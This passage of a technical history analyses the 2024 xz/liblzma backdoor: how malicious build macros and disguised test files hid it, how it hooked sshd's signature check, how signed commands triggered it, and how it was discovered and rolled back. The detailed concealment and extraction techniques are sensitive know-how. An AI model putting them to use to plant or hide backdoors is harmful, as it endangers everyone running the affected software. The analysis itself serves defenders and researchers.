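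In *autoreconf --force seemingly does not forcibly update everything* (2024), Jover reported as a possible bug that the "force" option did not replace everything. Bruno Haible (2024) replied that this was intended. Without serial numbers, a project that needed a new macro would get the old one on every system that still shipped it, and Red Hat's commercial releases would ship it for ten years or more. Haible added that if the tools had preferred lower serial numbers, the attacker would have chosen 1 instead of 30. On Fedora's list, Jones (2024), the Red Hat employee Jia Tan had written to about Fedora 40, said that the tools would restore the genuine macro only if someone deleted the altered one first.

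On 15 February Jia Tan also added the macro's name to .gitignore, the list of files that Git ignores. Collin calls this change correct in his review, because the same tools generate the file along with several other macros. But Jover noted that anyone who used the project's list to decide which differences between the tarball and the repository to ignore would have skipped the malicious macro.

### From the marker to the first script

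When configure ran, the altered macro searched every file in the source tree for a line ending in four hash signs, five letters or digits and four more hash signs. This let it find the file it needed without containing the name of any test file. Cox ran the same search and got one result, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz. The first and third streams of that file held the words "Hello" and "World" with hash signs around them. A hash sign starts a comment in a shell script, so the markers had no effect when the script ran.

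The macro also did not name the program that would unpack the file. It took the letters after the last dot in the file's name, which are "xz", and used them as the command. The variable that held them had "prefix" in its name, although they are a suffix. Another command appeared to handle line endings but only printed the file unchanged.

The next step repaired the corrupt stream by swapping tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores. Jia Tan had damaged the file with the same swap. The xz program already on the machine could then decompress the stream, and the macro passed the resulting text to the shell to run.

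### Cutting the second file

The text was the first script, which mainly extracted a second script from good-large_compressed.lzma. It decompressed that file, then skipped 1,024 bytes of the output and kept the next 2,048, repeating this 16 times. Then it skipped another 1,024 bytes and kept a last piece, which was 939 bytes in version 5.6.1. The skipped bytes were filler, and the first 1,024 were all the letter A. One reader of Coldwind's post wondered whether the alternation was meant to make the file look like a real test that mixed data that compresses well with data that doesn't.

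The pieces that the script kept in 5.6.1 add up to

16 × 2,048 + 939 = 33,707 bytes.

The script then skipped the first 31,232 bytes of this data, which held the compiled object and weren't needed yet. The remaining 2,475 bytes held the second script. To read them, the first script replaced each byte value with another according to a fixed table, decompressed the result and ran it. Without the table, someone who had cut out exactly the right bytes would still not have recognised them as compressed data.

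In his walkthrough, Cox reverses the division and has the script keep the last 31,233 bytes. The mistake is easy to make, because the command normally keeps the end of its input. Coldwind explains that a plus sign before the number makes the output start at byte 31,233 instead. The file sizes support Coldwind's reading. The second script from version 5.6.0, which Freund attached to his report, is 8,236 bytes long. The 2,228 bytes left over in that version could well unpack to a text of that length, but no sensible compression would turn 8,236 bytes into more than 31,000.

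| | Version 5.6.0 | Version 5.6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen blocks of 2,048 bytes | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Last piece | 724 | 939 |
| Total kept | 33,492 | 33,707 |
| Front part, with the compiled object | 31,264 | 31,232 |
| Rest, with the second script | 2,228 | 2,475 |
| Compiled object after unpacking | 88,792 | 88,664 |

Bachmeyer repeated the extraction from the 5.6.1 files and recovered both scripts and the object file. Wherever he could, he decompressed the files with 7-Zip instead of xz, to guard against further tricks in xz itself.

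### One script, two runs

The second script ran twice, which confused several early readers. Fernhout (2024) asked the Openwall list whether this could be right and set out the order of events, and Bachmeyer confirmed it independently.

The script first ran at the end of configure, when it edited the Makefile for liblzma but did not yet unpack the object. It scattered its additions through the file and gave them names that fitted their surroundings, though one variable with "dir" in its name held the path of a file. The last addition was a long command that set a series of variables, which Cox considers entirely misdirection, and then decoded the first test file again. The script also changed some compiler and linker settings, one of which made programs look up the addresses of library functions at startup, when the object had to act.

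The second run began when make followed the edited Makefile. By then make had compiled liblzma's two checksum files normally, so a person watching the output saw nothing missing. The first test file again produced the first script, which produced the second script. This time the second script took a different branch and decrypted the first 31,232 bytes of the data, which it had skipped before.

The script decrypted the object with a variant of RC4, an old cipher that generates a sequence of key bytes and combines each with one byte of the message. Jia Tan wrote it in AWK, a text-processing language that nearly every Unix system has. RC4 normally combines bytes with exclusive-or, an operation AWK lacks, which is probably why the script added them instead. If *v* is the hidden byte and *k* the key byte, the decrypted byte is (*v* + *k*) mod 256. The cipher started from a fixed table whose entry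 *i* is (7*i* + 5) mod 256, and in 5.6.1 it discarded the first 8,192 key bytes. Anyone who had the script could decrypt the object, so the encryption could only stop people and scanning tools from recognising machine code in a test file.

The script decompressed the result and saved it under the name of a genuine object file, but with a hyphen in place of one underscore. It then edited a copy of crc64_fast.c, one of the checksum source files, and passed the copy straight to the compiler, so the file on disk never changed. The edit replaced a harmless function call with a call into the hidden object. The debugging information still named the original source file. The script did much the same to the other checksum file, although Cox thinks one would have been enough.

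The malicious build script deleted its temporary files when it finished. If the compiler or linker failed, the script restored the original object files and suppressed the error messages, so the person building xz got a clean library and no sign of a problem.

### When the script did nothing

Before doing any of this, the script checked its environment and exited silently if any condition was not met. The right-hand column below is partly inference, because Freund and Cox explain the purpose of only some of the conditions.

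| The script continued only if | People it thereby avoided alerting |
|---|---|
| the system was Linux (added in 5.6.1) | those who build xz on other operating systems |
| the processor was x86-64 | those who build for ARM and other processors, where the object could not have worked |
| the build used the gcc compiler and the GNU linker | developers who test with other tools, such as the clang compiler |
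| ifunc was switched on, and the checksum code looked as expected | Google's OSS-Fuzz, whose builds had ifunc switched off, and anyone who had patched the code |
| the build produced a shared library | those who build only the static version |
| the Makefile and related files contained the expected lines | packagers with unusual build set-ups, where the edits would have gone wrong |
| the build was making a Debian or RPM package | anyone who compiled the tarball by hand, including investigators |

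Most of these conditions would have been necessary even if the attacker had not wanted to hide the backdoor. The object contained x86-64 instructions and relied on ifunc, so it could run only on systems that supported both. But the conditions also helped hide the backdoor by preventing failed builds, which could have led to bug reports and prompted someone to read the build scripts.

The ifunc condition is more interesting because Jia Tan had already switched ifunc off in the OSS-Fuzz builds. Bachmeyer doubted the stated reason but did not dismiss it, and observed that the setting inconspicuously disabled the script in those builds, because the script would find no ifunc and stop.

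The package condition is the only one without a technical reason. The script looked for a file that every Debian package build contains, or for a setting that RPM, the package system of Fedora and Red Hat, makes when it builds for x86-64. The backdoor would have worked equally well in a library compiled by hand with the same compiler for the same processor. Freund thought the condition was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Someone who suspects a packaged library will often download the upstream release, compile it and compare the two. In this case the compiled copy would have had no backdoor, so the distribution would have seemed responsible. Freund at first thought that somebody had compromised Debian's package.

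The first script in 5.6.1 checks for Linux five times in a row. Coldwind found this funny and thought an earlier omission might have caused trouble. A sixth check, in the second script, has no effect because it lacks spaces around an equals sign.

The scripts also contain a clue to when the work began. One of them looks for a source file by a name that Collin introduced on 11 January 2024, when he tidied up the checksum code. Cox assumes that the attacker had been working on the scripts well before then and had to adapt them to the new name. Bachmeyer thinks, from the timing of the ifunc changes, that the compiled object was well into development by mid-2023. Neither has direct evidence, though 88 kilobytes of working machine code would be a lot to produce in the six weeks between Collin's change and the first backdoored release.

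### New test files and room for more

To stop the Valgrind errors, Jia Tan had to change the hidden object, which meant replacing two binary files that were only two weeks old. In the commit message, quoted in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan attributed the replacement to random data and the lack of a constant seed. A seed is the number from which a program calculates a sequence of seemingly random numbers, so the same program with the same seed produces the same sequence.

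Jia Tan's explanation was false, because the files contained programs that no seed would have regenerated. But the encrypted parts look random, so it was hard to doubt the explanation by looking at the files. A reviewer could have tested it by asking for the seed and the program that generated the files. Jia Tan committed neither, and nobody seems to have asked for them. Collin now applies a stricter standard. His review mentions a leftover commit that no longer does anything, which he kept in case someone adds proper files together with a program that generates them.

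Besides changing the object, the replacement altered the table for decoding the second script and doubled the number of key bytes that the cipher discarded. According to Freund, the object no longer contained the names of its internal functions, which made it harder to analyse. At about the same time, Jia Tan added the first test specifically for bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz. It checked that the file's first stream decompressed. Bachmeyer reads this as an attempt to cover tracks, because the test gave the file a visible purpose that it had lacked in 5.6.0.

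Jia Tan also added a way to run new code from later test files. The second script in 5.6.1 searches the test directory for a pair of short, meaningless strings in two places, one for each run. If it finds both strings in the same file, it takes the bytes between them, decodes and decompresses them, and runs the result as a script. Neither release contains a file with these strings. Cox and Coldwind both conclude that the mechanism was for later updates. Compression projects often add test files, so the attacker could have added an ordinary-looking one without having to invent another reason to rewrite existing ones. The next tarball would have picked up the new code without any change to the macro or to the two original files.

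Both versions of the second script also contain commands to run the contents of variables that the script never sets. Cox suggests that the attacker may have used them to print information while testing, or that they may be more places to insert code later.

### Two halves in two places

The repository and the tarball each held part of the attack. The repository contained new binary test files, a README entry for the corrupt one, an extra line in .gitignore and, from March, a test. It lacked the macro, so a build from it produced a clean library. Freund noted that the "source code" archives GitHub makes automatically for each release lacked the altered line, so builds from those were clean too. The project's GitHub page offered both downloads of the same version, but only the one Jia Tan had packed could produce a backdoored library.

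The tarball was complete, but few people read tarballs. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls checking all of a distribution's tarballs for differences from their repositories "hard and boring work for humans". In an LWN discussion of the backdoor, a reader named mjg59 pointed out that a configure script is supposed to influence the build and that test files for a compressor are bound to be binary. For mjg59, that left the difference between repository and tarball as the only red flag, and people largely expected that too.

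Jover saw another difficulty in separating the harmless differences from the harmful one. A checker could discard every generated file and compare the rest, but would first need a list of generated files, and the attacker had given the malicious file a name that belonged on that list.

Jia Tan seems to have hidden the bulky part of the code in test files, where people expect unreadable data, and the small readable part in a build script, where people seldom look. This division also explains why Collin could leave the test files in the project's history. According to Larhzu, the main nuisance they still cause is that antivirus software flags them.

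The malicious code is hard to spot even in the right file. Adrian posted the altered macro to Debian's list and asked the other developers whether they could find and describe the malicious part without reading anyone's explanation. They knew that something was there, which no reviewer had known in February. The macro alone shows a pattern search and a swap of a few characters. A reader has to run the search on the unpacked tarball, as Cox did, to learn that it leads to a test file.

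## Reverse engineering the payload: what it did inside the SSH server

After a successful build, liblzma contained about 88 kilobytes of machine code with no source. Florian Weimer extracted the object file from the library and Freund attached it to his report, so others could start analysing it at once. Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and had mostly watched what the code did. He recorded the branches the processor took with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two runs diverged.

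Others translated the machine code into something close to C and tried to work out what each function did. By 30 March smx-smx had begun a public list of the functions, *XZ Backdoor Analysis and symbol mapping*, which readers corrected in the comments. When one reader asked whether the attacker had really called a function "backdoor_init", smx-smx replied that the names were guesses, because only the attacker's side had the originals.

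### How indirect functions let the code run early

Hans Jansen's patches had made liblzma use ifunc to choose between a plain version of its checksum routine and a faster one for newer processors. With ifunc, the developer writes a small function, called a resolver, that the system calls at start-up to find out which version to use (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*). Liblzma's resolvers called `__get_cpuid` to check which instructions the processor supported. The malicious build script removed one underscore from that name, so the resolvers called `_get_cpuid`, a function in the hidden object.

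The early start mattered because of how programs find library functions. A program can't know in advance where its libraries will be in memory, so the dynamic linker, the part of Linux that loads them, writes their functions' addresses into the global offset table, and the program looks them up there. Anyone who can edit the table can redirect the program's calls. sshd has the linker fill in the whole table at start-up and then make it read-only, so that an attacker who later finds a memory bug can't change it. But the linker also runs the resolvers during start-up, while the table is still writable, as Cox points out in *The xz attack shell script*. This protection therefore ensured that the backdoor ran while it could edit the table.

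Liblzma has two resolvers, one for each type of checksum, and both called the malicious function. The first call only added one to a counter. The second started the backdoor, which briefly replaced the address of a processor-query function in liblzma's table with the address of its own main routine, called the function through the table, and then restored the original address. To someone reading the code, this would have looked like another processor query.

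### Checks on the environment

The code then checked whether it was running in an SSH server that the system had started normally. Freund found by experiment that the program's name had to be /usr/sbin/sshd and that the environment variable TERM had to be absent. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and TERM describes the user's terminal. TERM is normally set when a person starts sshd by hand, but not when systemd starts it.

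Binarly, a firmware security company, later produced a longer list of the conditions that stopped the backdoor, based on the code, in an analysis that Openwall (2024) archived on 16 April. The backdoor also stopped if it found environment variables that indicate a graphical display or are used to debug the linker, or if sshd had started with its debugging option, -d. Freund had noticed that the backdoor failed when he set one of these variables, LD_BIND_NOT, which changes how the linker stores addresses. He took this as a sign of how the attack worked, but the backdoor's check for the variable might be enough to explain the failure.

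Kaspersky, a Russian security company, gives a shorter list in Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, its first article on the code. The list has only one variable, with the meaningless name yolAbejyiejuvnup, which the article calls a kill switch, a way to turn the backdoor off. Binarly suspected the same purpose but found no code that referred specifically to this string. It found that almost any string without spaces that the backdoor could recognise would turn it off. The longer list is more convincing because Freund had seen TERM stop the backdoor before anyone had read the code.

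The backdoor also tried to detect debuggers. A debugger often pauses a program by overwriting an instruction, so the backdoor checked whether the standard first instruction of its functions was intact. To get around this check, smx-smx replaced the start of one function with an instruction that jumps to itself, which kept sshd looping there, then attached a debugger and restored the original instruction.

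### Searching memory without readable names

Analysts usually begin by listing the text in a file, since function names and error messages reveal a lot about what it does. Michael Karcher (2024), a reverse engineer, told the Openwall list on 31 March that the object contained no readable strings, even in disguised form. It recognised every name it needed with a single finite automaton, a table of states and transitions that processes a text one character at a time. Kaspersky describes the same structure as a trie, a tree in which each character selects a branch. A name that reaches the end of a branch yields a number, and the code compared only these numbers. For example, "system", the function that runs a command, yields 0x9F8. A search for suspicious words therefore finds nothing, but a researcher known as q3k decoded the tree and published the full list of strings.

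With this tool the backdoor read the symbol tables, the lists of functions that each program and library carries, directly from memory, checking each name until one gave the right number. Freund identified this search as the slow step that had led him to investigate. Many of the lookups were also disguised as memory requests. They called lzma_alloc, liblzma's ordinary function for requesting memory, with a fake allocator that returned a function's address instead. In place of the amount of memory, the backdoor passed the number for the function's name.

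The backdoor needed some functions and data inside sshd that had no useful entry in a symbol table, so it contained a small disassembler, which decodes machine instructions. Binarly found that it located functions by searching for instructions that used any of 27 known strings, such as the error message "Could not get agent socket". It found sshd's list of host keys, which identify the server to its users, in a similar way.

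### A temporary hook in the dynamic linker

The main target was RSA_public_decrypt, a function in OpenSSL's cryptographic library that sshd uses to check signatures. The backdoor could not simply change the function's entry in sshd's table, because the linker processed liblzma before sshd and would have overwritten the change when it later filled in the entry.

It solved this with the linker's audit interface, a debugging feature that calls a developer's library each time the linker finds the address of a function. Normally the developer has to request this when starting the program. The backdoor instead changed the linker's records in memory to show a registered audit library, and gave its own function as the one to call. It also used the disassembler here, to find those records by examining the linker's instructions.

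From then on, the linker called the backdoor for one function after another in sshd. When the linker reached RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor saved the function's real address, replaced it in the table with the address of its own version, and removed the hook. The linker then made the table read-only, which also protected the change.

The backdoor changed an address in a table of data in memory and left sshd's code as it was. This answers a reader of smx-smx's notes, who asked how a library could overwrite that code when Linux systems normally don't allow memory to be writable and executable at the same time. Comparing the sshd program on disk with a clean copy would have revealed nothing.

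Besides RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor could target RSA_get0_key or EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA, and it stopped after redirecting one of the three. Binarly managed to trigger the backdoor only through RSA_public_decrypt.

### What happened to a login attempt

SSH users can authenticate with a certificate, which is a public key that an authority has signed. The certificate contains the authority's public key, and sshd uses that key to check the signature. A stranger can therefore make sshd process a key of their choice before authenticating.

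An RSA public key consists of two numbers, a small exponent and a modulus *N* that is usually hundreds of bytes long. *N* should be the product of two secret primes, but a client can send any number of the right size. The attacker's messages were to travel in *N*, as Kaspersky explains in a later article, Securelist's *XZ backdoor*. The replacement function treated the first 16 bytes as three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and calculated the type of message:

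*t* = (*a* × *b* + *c*) mod 2^64

If *t* was greater than 3, the function passed the key to the real RSA_public_decrypt and the login continued as usual. An honest user's key would almost always take this path, because its bytes are close to random and the chance that *t* is 0, 1, 2 or 3 is about 4 in 2^64, or one in 4.6 billion billion.

If *t* was in range, the function decrypted the rest of *N* with ChaCha20, a standard cipher. The key was the first 32 bytes of the attacker's public key, which was in every copy of the backdoored library. Anyone with the library could therefore decrypt a captured message, so the encryption hid the contents only from casual observers. A digital signature at the start of the decrypted text provided the real protection.

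A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can check them but not produce them. The scheme here was Ed448, which has public keys of 57 bytes and signatures of 114 bytes. If *m* stands for the options and the command, *K* for the server's host key and *σ* for the signature, the backdoor acted only if

Verify(*pk*, *t* ‖ *m* ‖ SHA-256(*K*), *σ*) = true,

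where *pk* is the attacker's public key, ‖ means that one piece follows another, and SHA-256 is a function that reduces any data to a 32-byte fingerprint. If the check failed for all of the server's host keys, the login attempt went to the real function.

The fingerprint tied each signed message to a single server, because host keys normally differ between machines. Kaspersky thinks the attacker wanted to stop researchers from capturing a message and using it on other servers. The signature did not cover the time or the connection, however, so the same message would presumably have worked again on the same server.

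A valid message had one of four effects, by Kaspersky's account:

| Type *t* | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Allowed root logins and let the attacker send further signed commands in fake keys |
| 1 | Allowed root logins and made sshd accept any password |
| 2 | Ran the command in the message |
| 3 | Ended the connection |

For type 2, the backdoor passed the command to "system" and could run it under any user and group the attacker specified. By default the command ran with the rights of sshd's monitor, the part of the server that keeps full control of the machine while a less privileged process handles the network. OpenSSH divides the work this way to limit the damage from a bug in the exposed part, but the backdoor was also present in the monitor.

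### Code execution and login bypass

When Freund published his report, he had not worked out what the replacement function checked for. He wrote that it probably allowed "some form of access or other form of remote code execution". Many people first described the backdoor as an authentication bypass, a way of logging in without valid credentials. According to the internet company Akamai, further analysis showed that the backdoor allowed remote code execution.

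A type 2 message ran a command while sshd was still checking a key, so it needed no account or session, and the login could then fail like any other. Someone who bypasses authentication still opens a session in an account, and the server's session rules and logs may apply to it. Forbidding root logins or requiring a second password would not have protected a server against a type 2 message.

The early description was correct but incomplete. On 6 April a researcher known as blasty, whose posts Openwall preserved, reported that a signed message could also install further hooks and open an interactive session with any password. These commands were split across several fake keys, and their signature also covered the current connection's identifier, so a recorded command would not have worked in another one.

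The backdoor could also hide such logins by replacing sshd's logging function, dropping most messages and reporting successful logins as failed. In Binarly's tests, the log normally showed an accepted password for root, but with this option on it showed only a connection opening and closing. Binarly still thought the logging code was unfinished, because traces of the attempt remained. PAM, the Linux system for managing logins, kept its own record of the session unless the attacker disabled it too.

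### A backdoor that only one party could use

Anyone who knew the username that opened the tampered version of vsFTPd could try it on every vsFTPd server on the internet and see which ones responded. The xz trigger required a private key, so although analysts knew the message format, the cipher and the public key within days, they still could not produce a message that an infected server would accept.

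This also ruled out scanning for infected servers. A test message without a valid signature went to the real function, so an infected server gave the same answer as a clean one. The delay was visible from outside, but logins can be slow for many reasons. Binarly adds that other attackers could not have exploited bugs in the backdoor's later functions, because those functions ran only after the signature check. Theorists have described neural networks with a similar check.

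Defenders could check their own machines with a short script by Vegard Nossum, included in Freund's report, that estimated whether an installed sshd was vulnerable. They could also run a fake vulnerable server to detect attempts to use the backdoor. Xzbot, a set of tools by a researcher with the handle amlw, includes one, according to *social @ 2024-04-01* (2024). Such a server can recognise a backdoor message by its header, and its operator can then decrypt the message and check the signature with the attacker's public key. This does not show which other servers are infected.

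To trigger the backdoor, researchers had to replace its public key with one whose private key they held. Xzbot can make this change in a copy of liblzma, and it includes a program that then sends valid commands. Binarly used a modified version of xzbot for its tests. The patched backdoor otherwise matches the original, so researchers can study its behaviour, but their key does not work on servers the attacker had infected.

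Finding the public key took some work, because the object did not store it as data. When Kaspersky's analysts first saw the code that produced the key, it looked as if the attacker had created a public key before the private one, which should be impossible. In fact the key was spread over the backdoor's own instructions. An x86 processor has more than one encoding for some instructions that do the same thing, such as copying a value from one register (a small store inside the processor) to another. The attacker used these instructions to represent ones and zeros. The code scanned 456 of them as it ran, one for each bit of the key:

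57 bytes × 8 = 456 bits

The result was still encrypted, but with a key that the code could calculate from a block of zeros. Changing the backdoor's code would probably have changed the hidden bits and so broken the key. Binarly concluded from this that the attacker meant to use a different key for each version.

### How long the analysis took

On 1 April, three days after Freund's report, xzbot was public with a working demonstration. The same day, Bojan Zdrnja (2024) wrote in *The amazingly scary xz sshd backdoor* that he had been taking the code apart for quite some time and could spend two more weeks on it. The login bypass came to light five days later, and Binarly's detailed reconstruction was available by 16 April, 18 days after the disclosure. Kaspersky's article on the commands and the hidden key followed. This was fast for deliberately confusing code, but many people were working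 on it at once, and Freund had already identified the library to examine and the function it replaced.

Some questions are still open. EVP_PKEY_set1_RSA, one of the alternative targets, does not exist in the version of sshd that Kaspersky examined, 9.7p1. Kaspersky suggests it was left over from a tool for generating the attacker's keys, or that a rare or old version of the server used it. Freund could not see why the hook altered two values in the linker that seemed to have no effect on the result, and Binarly's reconstruction includes the same step but does not explain it. Binarly also labelled two functions as assumptions: joining several keys to send longer commands, which fits what blasty had seen, and reading and writing the internal channel between sshd's processes. In January 2026 smx-smx was still updating the list of functions, which is titled as a work in progress.

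## Timing measurements and shipped versions: the discovery and its reach

### From a noisy benchmark to liblzma

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while running micro-benchmarks, which time very short operations. He wanted the machine as idle as possible so that other programs wouldn't disturb the results, but sshd kept using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the logins it was handling failed immediately because of wrong usernames. The best-known version of the story begins with Freund noticing that his logins had become slow, but he wrote on the Linux news site LWN that it didn't start that way.

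He examined sshd with perf, a tool that records where a program spends its time. sshd was spending much of its time in liblzma, in code that perf could not match to any function name. He became suspicious and then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, Valgrind had reported an odd error in his automatic tests of PostgreSQL.

For his report, Freund timed an attempt to log in to his own machine under a username that did not exist. It took 0.299 seconds with a clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The SSH client used 0.208 seconds of processor time in both cases, so it must have spent the extra half-second waiting for the server.

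The delay occurred even without a login. When Freund ran sshd just to print its help text, the command took about 0.5 seconds on an older machine. With the TERM variable set, which kept the backdoor inactive, it took about 0.01 seconds. sshd starts a new copy of itself for each connection, so the delay affected every login attempt, including those bound to fail. It came from the backdoor searching the symbol tables in memory for the functions it needed.

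At first Freund saw no slowdown when he started sshd by hand. Once he had worked out the conditions under which the backdoor ran, he could switch it on and off by changing one variable and compare two nearly identical runs. He recorded the branches each run took, using a feature of Intel processors, and paused the program with a debugger just before they diverged. A trace of a login with a public key then showed sshd's signature check going through the backdoor.

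Fedora's packagers had been dealing publicly with the Valgrind errors since 4 March, when Jones (2024) warned Fedora's developers of possible memory corruption in xz 5.6.0 and asked anyone who hit the bug for a fuller record of what the program had been doing. Nobody understood the cause yet, but he had found that building xz without ifunc avoided the errors. After the disclosure, Jones (2024) explained that the errors came from a bug in the backdoor, which his workaround had disabled. He had also told Jia Tan about the errors. When 5.6.1 came out, which fixed the errors, Fedora's development version adopted it, switched ifunc back on and became vulnerable again.

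### One day of secrecy

Freund sent a preliminary report to Debian while he still thought the problem had originated there. When he realised it came from upstream, he wrote to a private mailing list where distributions prepare for security announcements. Cox dates both messages to 28 March. One of the distributions informed CISA.

The members of the private list disagreed about when to publish. Solar Designer wrote that there was no clear policy for such a case and that some members wanted to publish immediately. He suggested waiting one day as a compromise, so that distributions could prepare updates for users to install when they read the news. He also thought it might be better to have fewer vulnerable systems by then, since nobody knew how the attacker would react. Meanwhile, Freund was improving his wording as people sent him comments.

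The security researcher Tavis Ormandy said he would have argued for immediate open discussion. He pointed out that an attacker may always know already, and he did not think that was a good reason to hold back a patch. Freund answered, "What patch? You mean going back to an older version?" He added that he would have hesitated to use the private list at all if distributions had not been given a short time to prepare.

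Freund posted his findings publicly at 15:51 UTC on 29 March. According to Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), Fedora 40 had reverted to version 5.4.6 at 04:33 that day, and Fedora's development version followed at 15:21, half an hour before the post. Debian's *News for package xz-utils* shows the older code entering unstable on 28 March and testing on 29 March.

The delay probably did little harm, because only the holder of the secret key could use the backdoor, and that person had already had a month to do so. But the roll-backs were public, and anyone watching Debian's uploads on 28 March would have seen a package whose version number marked it as "really" 5.4.5. The attacker could therefore have had almost a day to use the backdoor or erase traces of its use.

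### Roll-backs and rebuilt machines

Users received different advice. Debian and Kali Linux, a Debian-based distribution for security testers, told them to update. Red Hat told people to stop using Fedora's development version immediately, for work or at home. CISA asked users to downgrade and look for signs of malicious activity. The strictest advice came from openSUSE, a community distribution sponsored by SUSE. Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, recommended reinstalling any affected machine whose SSH server was reachable from the internet, and replacing passwords and keys. He thought checking the machine itself would probably not reveal a break-in.

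The versions people went back to, 5.4.5 in Debian and 5.4.6 in Fedora, were also Jia Tan's work. On 29 March nobody had reviewed Jia Tan's two years of commits, so for the first weeks distributions were trusting that the attacker had not started before 5.6.0. Collin has since confirmed a backdoor only in 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

Distributions also had to consider their build machines, which run the distribution's own software, so malicious code in one library could in principle reach other packages. According to Cox's timeline, Debian halted its builds on 30 March to reinstall those machines with the stable release. Debian also postponed 12.6, an update to its stable release, while it investigated (Norwood, 2024). Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, went further. It announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024) that it would delete every package built for Ubuntu 24.04 since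 26 February and rebuild them all on new machines, which moved the beta from 4 to 11 April.

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and their repositories, which cut Collin off from most of the evidence. He had his account back within days, but the repositories became available again only on 9 April. On 15 April he published a first, unfinished review of Jia Tan's work. The full review came out on 29 May, along with clean releases of XZ Utils. Collin had considered going straight to 5.8.0, but decided that a cleaned-up 5.6.2 would be clearer. Debian accepted 5.6.2 into unstable on 15 June.

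### Who received the backdoor

A distribution could ship one of the two bad versions without shipping a working backdoor. The table distinguishes these cases, using the distributions' own notices, Cox's dates and Jones's list of Fedora builds. The last column shows whether the packages contained the malicious code in a form that could have worked on an ordinary x86-64 machine running sshd.

| Distribution and channel | Version | Period in 2024 | Working backdoor? |
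|---|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | 26 February to 28 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 | 5 to 29 March | Yes |
| Fedora development version (Rawhide) | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | Late February to 29 March | Yes, except in builds with ifunc off |
| Fedora 40 before release | 5.6.0 | Late February to about 6 March | Yes, in the first two builds |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | 5.6.0 or later | 7 to 28 March | Yes |
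| Kali Linux | 5.6.0 | 26 to 29 March | Yes |
| Ubuntu 24.04 before release, "proposed" updates only | 5.6.0 | Until late March | Yes, for those who opted in |
| Arch Linux | 5.6.0, then 5.6.1 | 24 February to 28 March | No |

Kali Linux's *All about the xz-utils backdoor* (2024) gives the dates for Kali. OMG! Ubuntu reported that the affected version never reached Ubuntu's daily test images, so only people who had turned on proposed updates could have installed it. CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* adds Homebrew and pkgsrc to the list of package managers that distributed the bad versions. Neither makes Debian or RPM packages, so the malicious script should have done nothing there. Bonaccorso counted Debian packages as compromised from 5.5.1alpha, probably as a precaution, since that version was uploaded on 1 February, three weeks before the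 malicious test files appeared.

Fedora 40 caused the most confusion. Red Hat first wrote that the malicious code had not taken effect there, and when it corrected its notice on 30 March, it still wrote that the beta did not appear to be affected by "the actual malware exploit". But Jones (2024) listed the first two Fedora 40 builds as vulnerable. His account is more convincing because he maintained the package and knew which builds had ifunc turned on. Fedora had offered these builds only through its updates-testing channel, but that channel is on by default in pre-release versions, so people could have received them without choosing to. Jones called it luck that a freeze before the beta then kept Fedora 40 on the accidentally harmless build of 5.6.0 while the development version moved to 5.6.1.

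Two of the seven vulnerable builds on his list were for ELN, where Fedora compiles its packages the way the next Red Hat Enterprise Linux will. The backdoor had therefore reached the preparations for a commercial system, but not any released version of one.

Nobody has reported seeing the attacker use the backdoor. This is weak evidence that it was never used, because the backdoor could run a command without a login and suppress log messages. But it had reached only test systems and a few rolling distributions, which offer new versions continuously, and a patient attacker would probably have preferred to wait for more valuable machines.

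### How far it would have spread

When the backdoor was discovered, Debian's testing and unstable versions already had it, but its next stable release was more than a year away. Bruce Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024) puts the discovery only weeks before both Debian and Red Hat would have incorporated the backdoor. Fedora Magazine gives a more careful estimate. Fedora 40 was the starting point for CentOS Stream 10, from which Red Hat makes its next commercial release, so by that estimate, if the discovery had come two or three months later, the backdoor would also have affected Red Hat Enterprise Linux and relatives such as AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and Amazon Linux. Ubuntu 24.04 was probably in the most immediate danger. Its beta was a week away when Jia Tan asked for 5.6.1 to be included, and many organisations keep such long-term releases for years.

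The systemd change merged on 5 March would eventually have removed the backdoor's route into sshd. The change made libsystemd load compression libraries only when it needed them, and libsystemd doesn't need them to report that sshd is ready. A developer known as teknoraver wrote the change to leave rarely used libraries out of the system images that Linux uses while starting up, which would make those images smaller.

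Poettering's other route, through libselinux, may be less common than he implied. Solar Designer checked a few systems on which libsystemd loaded liblzma and found that libselinux did not. He also noted that the login modules Poettering had in mind would load too late for this backdoor, though an attacker could have designed a different one to use them. So the change would probably have stopped the attack wherever distributions adopted it. But a distribution that had already chosen an older libsystemd for its spring release would have kept the link to liblzma for as long as it supported that release.

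### Copies that outlived the recall

Package managers replace a bad version on machines that install updates, but they don't change existing container images, which are frozen file systems that developers download to run a program in isolation. For *Persistent Risk* (2025), the security company Binarly searched about 15 terabytes of images from Docker Hub, the largest public store of them, for signs of tampering such as the ifunc trick. It found 12 Debian images that still contained the backdoor in August 2025, nearly 17 months after the disclosure. The tagged ones all dated from 11 March 2024.

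Developers usually build their images on top of someone else's, so Binarly then looked for images based on those 12. Docker Hub doesn't list an image's descendants and holds nearly 12 million repositories. Binarly therefore picked likely candidates by hand and checked them with a script, which brought the total to more than 35. Four of the derived images carried the newest tag in their series, so a user who asked for the latest version could still have received the backdoor.

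The true number is probably higher. Binarly stopped at the second generation, and it examined only Debian images because Docker Hub keeps old ones. It does not know how many images from Fedora or openSUSE are affected. Each image poses little danger, though, because most containers run one application and no SSH server, and the attacker would need both the secret key and a network connection to the container. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that Debian's maintainers declined to remove their images because they were outdated anyway. Binarly agreed that people should use current images but thought leaving the old ones online was an unnecessary risk.

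### Whether the discovery was luck

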